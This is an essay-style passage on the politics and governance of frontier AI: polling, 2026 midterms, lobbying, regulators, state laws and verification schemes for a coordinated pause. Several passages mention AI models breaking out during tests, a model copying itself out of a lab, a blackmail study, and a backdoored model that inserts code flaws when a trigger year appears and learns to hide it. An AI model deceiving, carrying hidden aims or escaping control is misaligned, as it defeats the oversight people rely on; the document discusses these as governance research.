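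Measured support for a new AI regulator varies with the question asked. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But when Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to do it, only 33 percent included a new federal agency, while 48 percent included independent experts outside government and industry. A legislator could cite the first result to defend setting up an agency, and an opponent could cite the second.

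In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of respondents distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies to manage it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It is also unclear whether either party has an advantage on the issue. Labow found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage among voters that same month. A party that isn't sure an issue will win it votes has less reason to spend time on it.

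Politicians' staff seem to have understood this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters in November, while 93 percent expected inflation to be. This differs from the mistakes people make about climate policy, because the staff were predicting what would decide votes and were largely right.

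### The midterm elections

In the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

How much AI mattered to voters depends on what pollsters asked. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. But voters in the same polling put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. In an October AP-NORC survey that let people name several issues, 35 percent included AI among the most important to their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy.

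Data centres mattered more. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and most voters opposed having one built in their community. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local votes on measures affecting data centres. In 27 of these, voters approved restrictions or declared their opposition, and in the other 13 they rejected proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review data centres and other developments.

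Those votes were about more than AI. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more of them when Netflix already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angrier about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI was doing. The law professor Nathaniel Persily suspected broader anxiety about AI had influenced how people saw data centres.

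If so, the vote on data centres let people who were worried about AI act on that worry by keeping a building out of their town, when they had no vote on whether a lab should train its next model. Blocking data centres may slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but it does nothing to make the models safer, and companies can build elsewhere. Mamo pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment.

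### Who gains and who pays

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group with more at stake in total. Members of the large group are tempted to free-ride by leaving the campaigning to others.

Suppose a safety law would cost five labs $2 billion each in lost profits and make 250 million adults safer, by an amount worth $100 to each of them. The law would cost $10 billion in total and do $25 billion worth of good.

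A campaign against the law costs $100 million and lowers the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That saves each lab 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, on average. Any one lab would therefore pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

Suppose writing to legislators would take a citizen an hour, which they value at $20, and would raise the law's chance of passing by one in a million. If the law is worth $100 to them, their expected gain from writing is a hundredth of a cent, so a selfish citizen would not write.

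Alarm alone does not fix this. If frightening news convinced people that the law was worth $100,000 to each of them, the writer's expected gain from the letter would be 10 cents, still far less than $20. But few people who write to legislators consider only their own gain. A citizen who cared about everyone else's safety as much as their own would value the letter at $25 billion divided by a million, or $25,000, even before the alarm. Campaigns for public causes depend on people like this, and on organisations that can pay staff to do the work.

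The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted the politics of regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: a small group gets what it wants and few people notice |
| **Benefits are spread widely** | Entrepreneurial politics: a small group resists a law that would help everyone | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on what most people think |

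A law to slow frontier AI belongs under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because it would cost the labs and their investors money and make everybody safer. Wilson thought such laws pass when a "policy entrepreneur" gets a largely unorganised public to care, often by using a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. His book on dangerous cars attracted wide attention after General Motors admitted investigating him, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

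Data centres are easier to organise against than the danger of losing control of AI, because their harms fall on the people who live near them. Those people know one another, can see the building site and can win by voting no. Losing control of AI would endanger everyone, so no town has a special reason to organise against it. This helps explain why policy moved quickly in dozens of local votes and slowly in Congress, though the same public worried about both data centres and losing control of AI.

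### The money on each side

The AI industry has organised as Olson would expect. Mills reported that Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its groups supported candidates from both parties. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state elections.

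That same month, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side through Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The announced sums favor the industry's opponents of strict rules by about eight to one, but donors announced them at different times, and they are not a full account of what each side spent.

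Companies also lobby officials directly. Meta disclosed spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each, far more than either had spent the year before. Companies lobby on taxes, energy and many other issues besides safety rules, and Anthropic spent some of its money arguing for regulation, so these totals do not measure opposition to regulation.

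It is hard to tell how much influence this money bought. A legislator who voted against a bill after receiving a donation might have opposed it anyway, and donors prefer to give to people who already agree with them. But political spending can also deter legislators without changing their views. In late 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Other legislators could then see that they might be targeted too if they sponsored such a law.

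Money probably has the most influence where few voters are paying attention, such as in the wording of a definition in a long bill. It has less when an issue is simple and people care about it, as the data-centre votes showed. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, thinks some industry leaders will publicly ask for rules while supporting both parties to keep those rules weak. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave critics a reason to suspect even a company that funds the other side.

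### Can regulators do the job?

Even if Congress passed a strict law on frontier AI, a regulator would have to enforce it. That regulator would need staff who understand the models, access to unreleased models, the legal power to stop a company, and the ability to decide before the company moves on to its next model.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies, evaluate their models and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

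The maximum fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of companies growing as fast as the labs. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. But a fine imposed in 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and if every quarter that year had matched it, the largest possible fine would be about $170 million.

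Europe's powers also took a long time to arrive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had almost nothing about general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for them during negotiations, passed the law in 2024 and gave companies another two years before the Commission could enforce those rules. At the same pace, a law proposed after the break-ins of 2026 would become enforceable in late 2031.

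Because its powers were already in place, the Commission could question Anthropic and OpenAI about how they contain and test their models, which it had reportedly done by mid-October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies over the break-ins as soon as that month. It may still lose, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. Even if they are right, an AI that escapes during a test is just as dangerous as one that escapes after its release.

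The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models through agreements with the labs, but Congress has not given it the power to block a model. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set it up, half of what Anthropic later gave to Public First Action.

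Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million of government funding and has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading labs and universities. That probably makes it the most expert of the three, but the government gave it no legal powers over companies, so it too relies on their cooperation. Europe's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on the most capable models.

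Any government will find it hard to catch up with the labs, because a lab can offer a good researcher many times a civil servant's salary, plus shares. The labs are also the first to learn what a new model can do. Even METR, which has six people working inside Anthropic, had to let the company remove evidence from what METR published.

An expert agency can sometimes make up for a lack of public attention. The National Security Agency (NSA) did so, if reports of a pause in code-breaking research are right. But the NSA wanted to protect a national advantage, and nobody has shown that the government would press AI labs as hard to give up an advantage.

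### Laws that passed anyway

Well-funded lobbies have not always won. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal, wanted by much of the industry, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The opponents included governors and attorneys general of both parties, who wanted to keep their powers, as well as children's safety groups and musicians. In Wilson's terms, this had become a fight between organised groups, because several of them had something particular to lose. President Trump tried again that December, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

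California needed two attempts to pass its law on frontier models. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill based partly on their report. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

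The California law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027. Developers will then have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

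Both laws came before the break-ins of 2026 and before any lab leader had called for a slowdown, so neither state needed those events to act. The laws had persistent sponsors, who fit Wilson's description of policy entrepreneurs, and governors who could claim to be balancing safety with innovation. California and New York are also markets that no lab wants to leave.

But neither law limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it, so a lab can obey both without falling behind its competitors. Wiener's first bill would have placed a heavier burden on the labs, and the governor vetoed it. One would expect this pattern if public support is strong enough to win transparency rules but too weak to impose a large burden on a few powerful companies. One would expect much the same pattern if governors feared losing AI companies to other states or countries.

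Public worry is not necessary for regulation either. People in China are among the world's most enthusiastic about AI, yet in August 2023 the government introduced rules for generative AI that required companies to have public-facing services assessed for security. It wanted to control what chatbots told people, and it did not need to win an election or persuade a legislature first. Democracies can therefore learn little from its speed, and the rules were mainly about content rather than losing control of AI.

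### What an alarm would change

In 1962, an alarm led the United States to regulate drugs more strictly. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and proposed a law to lower prices and make companies prove that their products were effective. The industry fought it, and by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it badly. Then, in July, The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Less than three months later, Congress unanimously passed a strong version of the bill, though without the price provisions.

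The scandal temporarily removed the obstacle that Olson described. Voters suddenly cared, and no politician wanted to be seen helping drug companies. But the scandal could work so fast because Kefauver had spent nearly three years preparing a bill and an agency with trained staff already existed to enforce it. President Kennedy also eventually supported the law.

In the autumn of 2026, Congress had AI bills before it and the break-ins had caused some alarm, but no federal agency could stop an AI release and the president opposed slowing down. The harm was also much harder to see than in photographs of injured children, because the break-ins hurt nobody and experts disagreed about what they meant. A worse incident could change that, and according to Mills, Penniman predicted that AI was only beginning to drive elections.

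Public attention might not last long enough to shape a law. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that attention follows a cycle. Alarm makes people enthusiastic about solving a problem, but they lose interest once they realise what the solution would cost. Navigator's figures show AI's salience rising until October, and nobody yet knows whether it kept rising after the election. Even if the public has lost interest, lobbyists will still be at work when the details of a law are negotiated, perhaps a year after the event that made it possible.

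A recognised alarm would therefore weaken some of these obstacles more than others. Low salience would fade first, as it had begun to in 2026, and that would reduce the advantage of organised money for some months. An alarm could also persuade legislators to fund inspectors, but hiring and training them would take years. It would do less to reduce the public's distrust of government, and could deepen that distrust if officials had ignored warnings.

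Politicians also wouldn't need an alarm to learn what the public thinks. By October 2026, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that Trump's administration and Congress did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Politicians could see that result, and they could also see that these voters cared more about the price of food. They would learn something new if an incumbent lost an election because of AI. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so politicians could learn little from either result.

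## Should effort go into alarming evidence or into ways to coordinate?

Congress could act quickly on the thalidomide scandal of 1962 because it already had a bill and a drug regulator to work with. It would have much less ready after an alarm about AI. People who want coordinated restraint can use their limited money and expertise to look for evidence that convinces more people of the danger, or to build tools that would let rivals hold back together once convinced.

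### Building models that misbehave

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed deliberately training misaligned models. They called these "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists breed to study disease. Researchers could use them to learn what kinds of training produce deception and which remedies remove it. Hubinger and colleagues also hoped that concrete examples would help people agree on the danger and, if necessary, on slowing down.

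In January 2024 came their best-known example, a model they had trained to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better. This suggests that developers might struggle to remove a hidden aim once a model has one. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such aims, so a sceptic can accept the result and remain unworried.

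Demonstrations have changed what labs do. For example, Anthropic changed Claude's training after the blackmail study. But that change made the product safer without slowing the company down.

Officials have also acted after a demonstration. In 2023 the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande brought to the White House a box of test tubes holding the ingredients for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked it in 2025. Casagrande's visit was only one influence on Biden's order, and it concerned people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. Officials also knew what remedy to ask for, because some suppliers already screened orders voluntarily.

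Briefings have persuaded some legislators to speak up. ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed dozens of lawmakers, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. A public list lets each lawmaker see who else is worried, which should make joining less embarrassing. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be interested, and signing a statement is easier than passing a law. A better test would be to offer briefings to a randomly chosen half of a legislature and compare how the two halves later voted.

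### Two gaps in the tools

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of the whole frontier. They did not ask for more evidence. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would involve. He expected governments to try it soon anyway, and feared they would choose a flawed version if nobody had worked out a better one.

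Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, pointed out that labs' policies barely cover what labs, cloud companies and governments would do together if the labs' precautions failed. The policies set capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and commit labs to withholding models that lack those safeguards. But if a model copied itself out of a lab and could not improve itself, for example, the organisations involved might be discussing such a case for the first time during the crisis.

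Mengesha proposed a public register of plans. An authority would describe possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger it to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. A company could also put up a bond that it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act, which would give others more reason to believe its plan.

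Mengesha expects the register to create common knowledge, though the proposal would let the authority restrict who could read the plans. Companies would also resist, because staying vague helps them bargain with regulators and rivals. One of Mengesha's models is the system for reporting disease outbreaks that raised the COVID-19 alarm in January 2020. Most governments heard that alarm and waited, which supports the idea of settling responses in advance.

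### How verification could work

A filed plan can't show that a rival has stopped training. Scher and colleagues describe how the parties to MIRI's draft treaty could check.

Governments would start by counting chips. They would find the chips companies already have by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

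The chip count has to be very accurate. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of a million chips, those 10,000 chips could reach the limit in less than three days.

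Next, inspectors would visit data centres to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, which the treaty would still allow. At first they would need continuing physical access. Engineers could later develop tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is being used, so fewer inspections would be needed.

A speed limit requires auditors to inspect the training itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every lab keep a database of its computing jobs, recording details such as how many chip-hours each used and which model it involved. The lab would then publish the share of its computing used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 percent without pacing to 20 percent with it.

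Dean and Larsen concede that labs determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size may be small enough to confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent. It would be far too large for MIRI's treaty, because 6 percent of a million H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about 12 hours.

Auditors could also check that labs wait before using new models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's weights. The lab could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90. Any change to the weights changes the code, so the lab could not secretly swap in another model. The auditor would not need to see the weights, which would help with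 the conflict between openness and secrecy that led Anthropic to redact METR's findings.

Auditors also need to know what counts as making models more capable. A limit on everything a lab does would restrict safety research too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a narrower definition. It counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, since labs would otherwise relabel their projects to avoid the limit.

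Another approach is to let a lab proceed only if it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objected that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to approve. A limit on computing is cruder, but auditors can check whether a lab is complying with it without knowing whether a model is aligned.

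| Task | What could start now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Recording new chips as manufacturers sell them | A full list of chips already in use |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits and continuing physical access | Tamper-resistant devices that report a chip's use |
| Monitoring training | Logs of computing jobs, checked by auditors | Logs that a determined cheat could not falsify |
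| Limiting research | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | A reliable way to detect a secret improvement in methods |

Much of what the first column lists would be enough for a government dealing with its own companies, because it can send in auditors and punish people who lie to them. Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring American labs to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work whose code and results they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Two governments that distrust each other would need more of what the second column lists.

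### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when countries agree on a danger but cannot check on one another. President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

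The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it under an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites during an exchange of visits. Alibek was only one scientist, and his leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. But his story suggests that inspections can not only catch cheats but also correct false beliefs about a rival.

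Countries have still not added inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft plan in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching violators. A germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Frontier AI training should be easier to monitor, because it takes a huge data centre that draws a lot of electricity. But as better methods reduce the computing needed, a secret AI project could become as hard to detect as a secret laboratory.

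### "We stop if you stop"

Verification would also help labs and governments make conditional commitments, in which each promises to stop if the others do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander mocks people who ignore the condition. A supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and the opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead. The supporter admits that a better objection is that China might agree and then secretly cheat.

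A binding conditional commitment can even solve a prisoner's dilemma. If Lab 1 has to copy Lab 2's choice, then with the earlier payoffs Lab 2 gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so it holds back. This works only if Lab 1 can see what Lab 2 is doing and something, such as a law or a large bond, stops Lab 1 from breaking its promise.

Two labs can also make conditional promises that never take effect. If each promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word. Treaties avoid this by specifying what must happen before they take effect. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect once 22 governments had ratified it, including the American, British and Soviet ones. Labs could similarly agree to pause on a certain date if auditors had confirmed that all of them were ready.

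Conditions in a lab's safety policy can also weaken safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without those safeguards. This protects Anthropic from falling behind, but if every lab had such a clause, one careless lab could lead all the others to lower their standards.

### Should one lab stop first?

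A lab could also stop without any promise from its rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI if it began improving itself too fast for society to manage. The company warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Alexander made a similar case at greater length in the post "Against SURA", which set off an argument in November. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that labs and countries should stop, and employees should quit, even if they expect others to keep racing.

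Alexander would prefer a global pause, but also wants to protect a fallback plan in case there isn't one. As summarised by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the plan is for the labs that care most about alignment to get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and work on making it safe, then release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

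Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, set out Alexander's premises and answered them. A day later Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more limited kind of pause. The main points were these:

- Alexander thinks a global pause will probably not happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback. Mowshowitz called this his strongest point. Irving's answer is that a lab can pause for a while and resume if nobody follows, so it doesn't have to stake everything on a global pause.
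- Alexander argues that a careful lab that stops throws away the fallback. Under Irving's plan, the lab would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, so it would keep its staff and some of its income. It would still lose part of its lead.
- Irving rejected the idea that a conditional pause must be easier to obtain than a unilateral one. A company with a conditional promise has to decide, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have done enough to trigger it, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and start at once.
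- Alexander thinks that telling people to stop unilaterally makes even a global pause less likely. Mowshowitz replied that people who quit labs and warn the public obviously do raise awareness. Jacob Coxon's resignation shortly before the September agreement fits this, though Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind.
- Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of further beliefs, such as that alignment is close to hopeless in a race or that racing is wrong whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz answered that someone could reject all of these and still have good reasons to stop.

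In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objected that the fallback amounts to racing. Any group that believes it is the good guys can use the same argument, much as two rivals in Tan's model can each believe they are the more careful one. Alexander replied, as quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his second choice after a global pause is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one.

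Irving and Alexander disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander defined SURA as having no plan for what to do if the race continues, whereas Irving's lab would resume training in that case. The remaining question is whether the chance that others will follow justifies what a lab would lose by stopping first.

Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to a lab, pausing alone for six weeks costs it 2, and the chance that others follow is f. The lab should try the pause if

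10f > 2(1 − f),

which means that f must be above about 17 percent. If the lab stopped for good, at a cost of 30, f would have to be above 75 percent. A limited pause therefore needs much less optimism.

A limited pause may persuade fewer rivals to follow, because a rival who knows that the lab will resume in six weeks can wait. Rivals also have to know about the pause, so Anthropic's six-week delay could not have prompted anyone to follow until Amodei revealed it.

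### Recognition multiplied by means

Suppose restraint requires both that decision-makers recognise the danger (probability r) and that a coordination mechanism works (probability m). If the two are independent, the chance of restraint is r × m.

| | Chance of success now | Gain from raising r by 0.1 | Gain from raising m by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, m = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| r = 0.1, m = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

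In the first case, people should work on mechanisms, and in the second on evidence. This assumes that the two improvements take the same effort. If the effort that raises r by 0.1 would raise m by only 0.01, then in the first case work on mechanisms would add 0.008, less than the 0.01 from work on evidence.

The advice also depends on who needs to recognize the danger. Several lab leaders say they accept it, so an agreement among labs may resemble the first row. A treaty would need the support of President Trump, who has dismissed the danger, and of Chinese leaders, whose private views are unclear. If r and m are both low, raising only one of them achieves little. Scher and colleagues, who designed much of how a treaty would work, acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

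Restraint may also do little good unless researchers use the extra time to make progress on safety. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts such progress as a third factor, alongside the ability to judge risks and the ability to hold back. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

The weakest assumption is that r and m are independent. Starting from the first row, suppose a frightening demonstration raises r to 0.9 and also persuades Congress to pay for inspectors, which raises m to 0.15. The chance of success rises from 0.08 to 0.135, a gain more than five times as large as when m stays the same. But if the demonstration mainly convinces governments that AI is a powerful weapon, they may start to hide their data centres. If that lowers m to 0.05, the chance of success is 0.045, lower than before the demonstration.

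Grace thinks many people around her overestimate the danger of alarming the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argued that too much AI regulation would do far less damage than too little, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident. Her argument is reassuring about domestic rules, but less so about the risk that a frightened government starts a secret project.

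Ways to coordinate can also make people more willing to recognize the danger. People who dislike a remedy tend to doubt the problem, so an official who thinks the only alternative to racing is surrender to China may take the danger more seriously once there is a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Inspectors also find evidence, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. This work can give outsiders a reason to worry, and it trains the people who would have to verify a pause.
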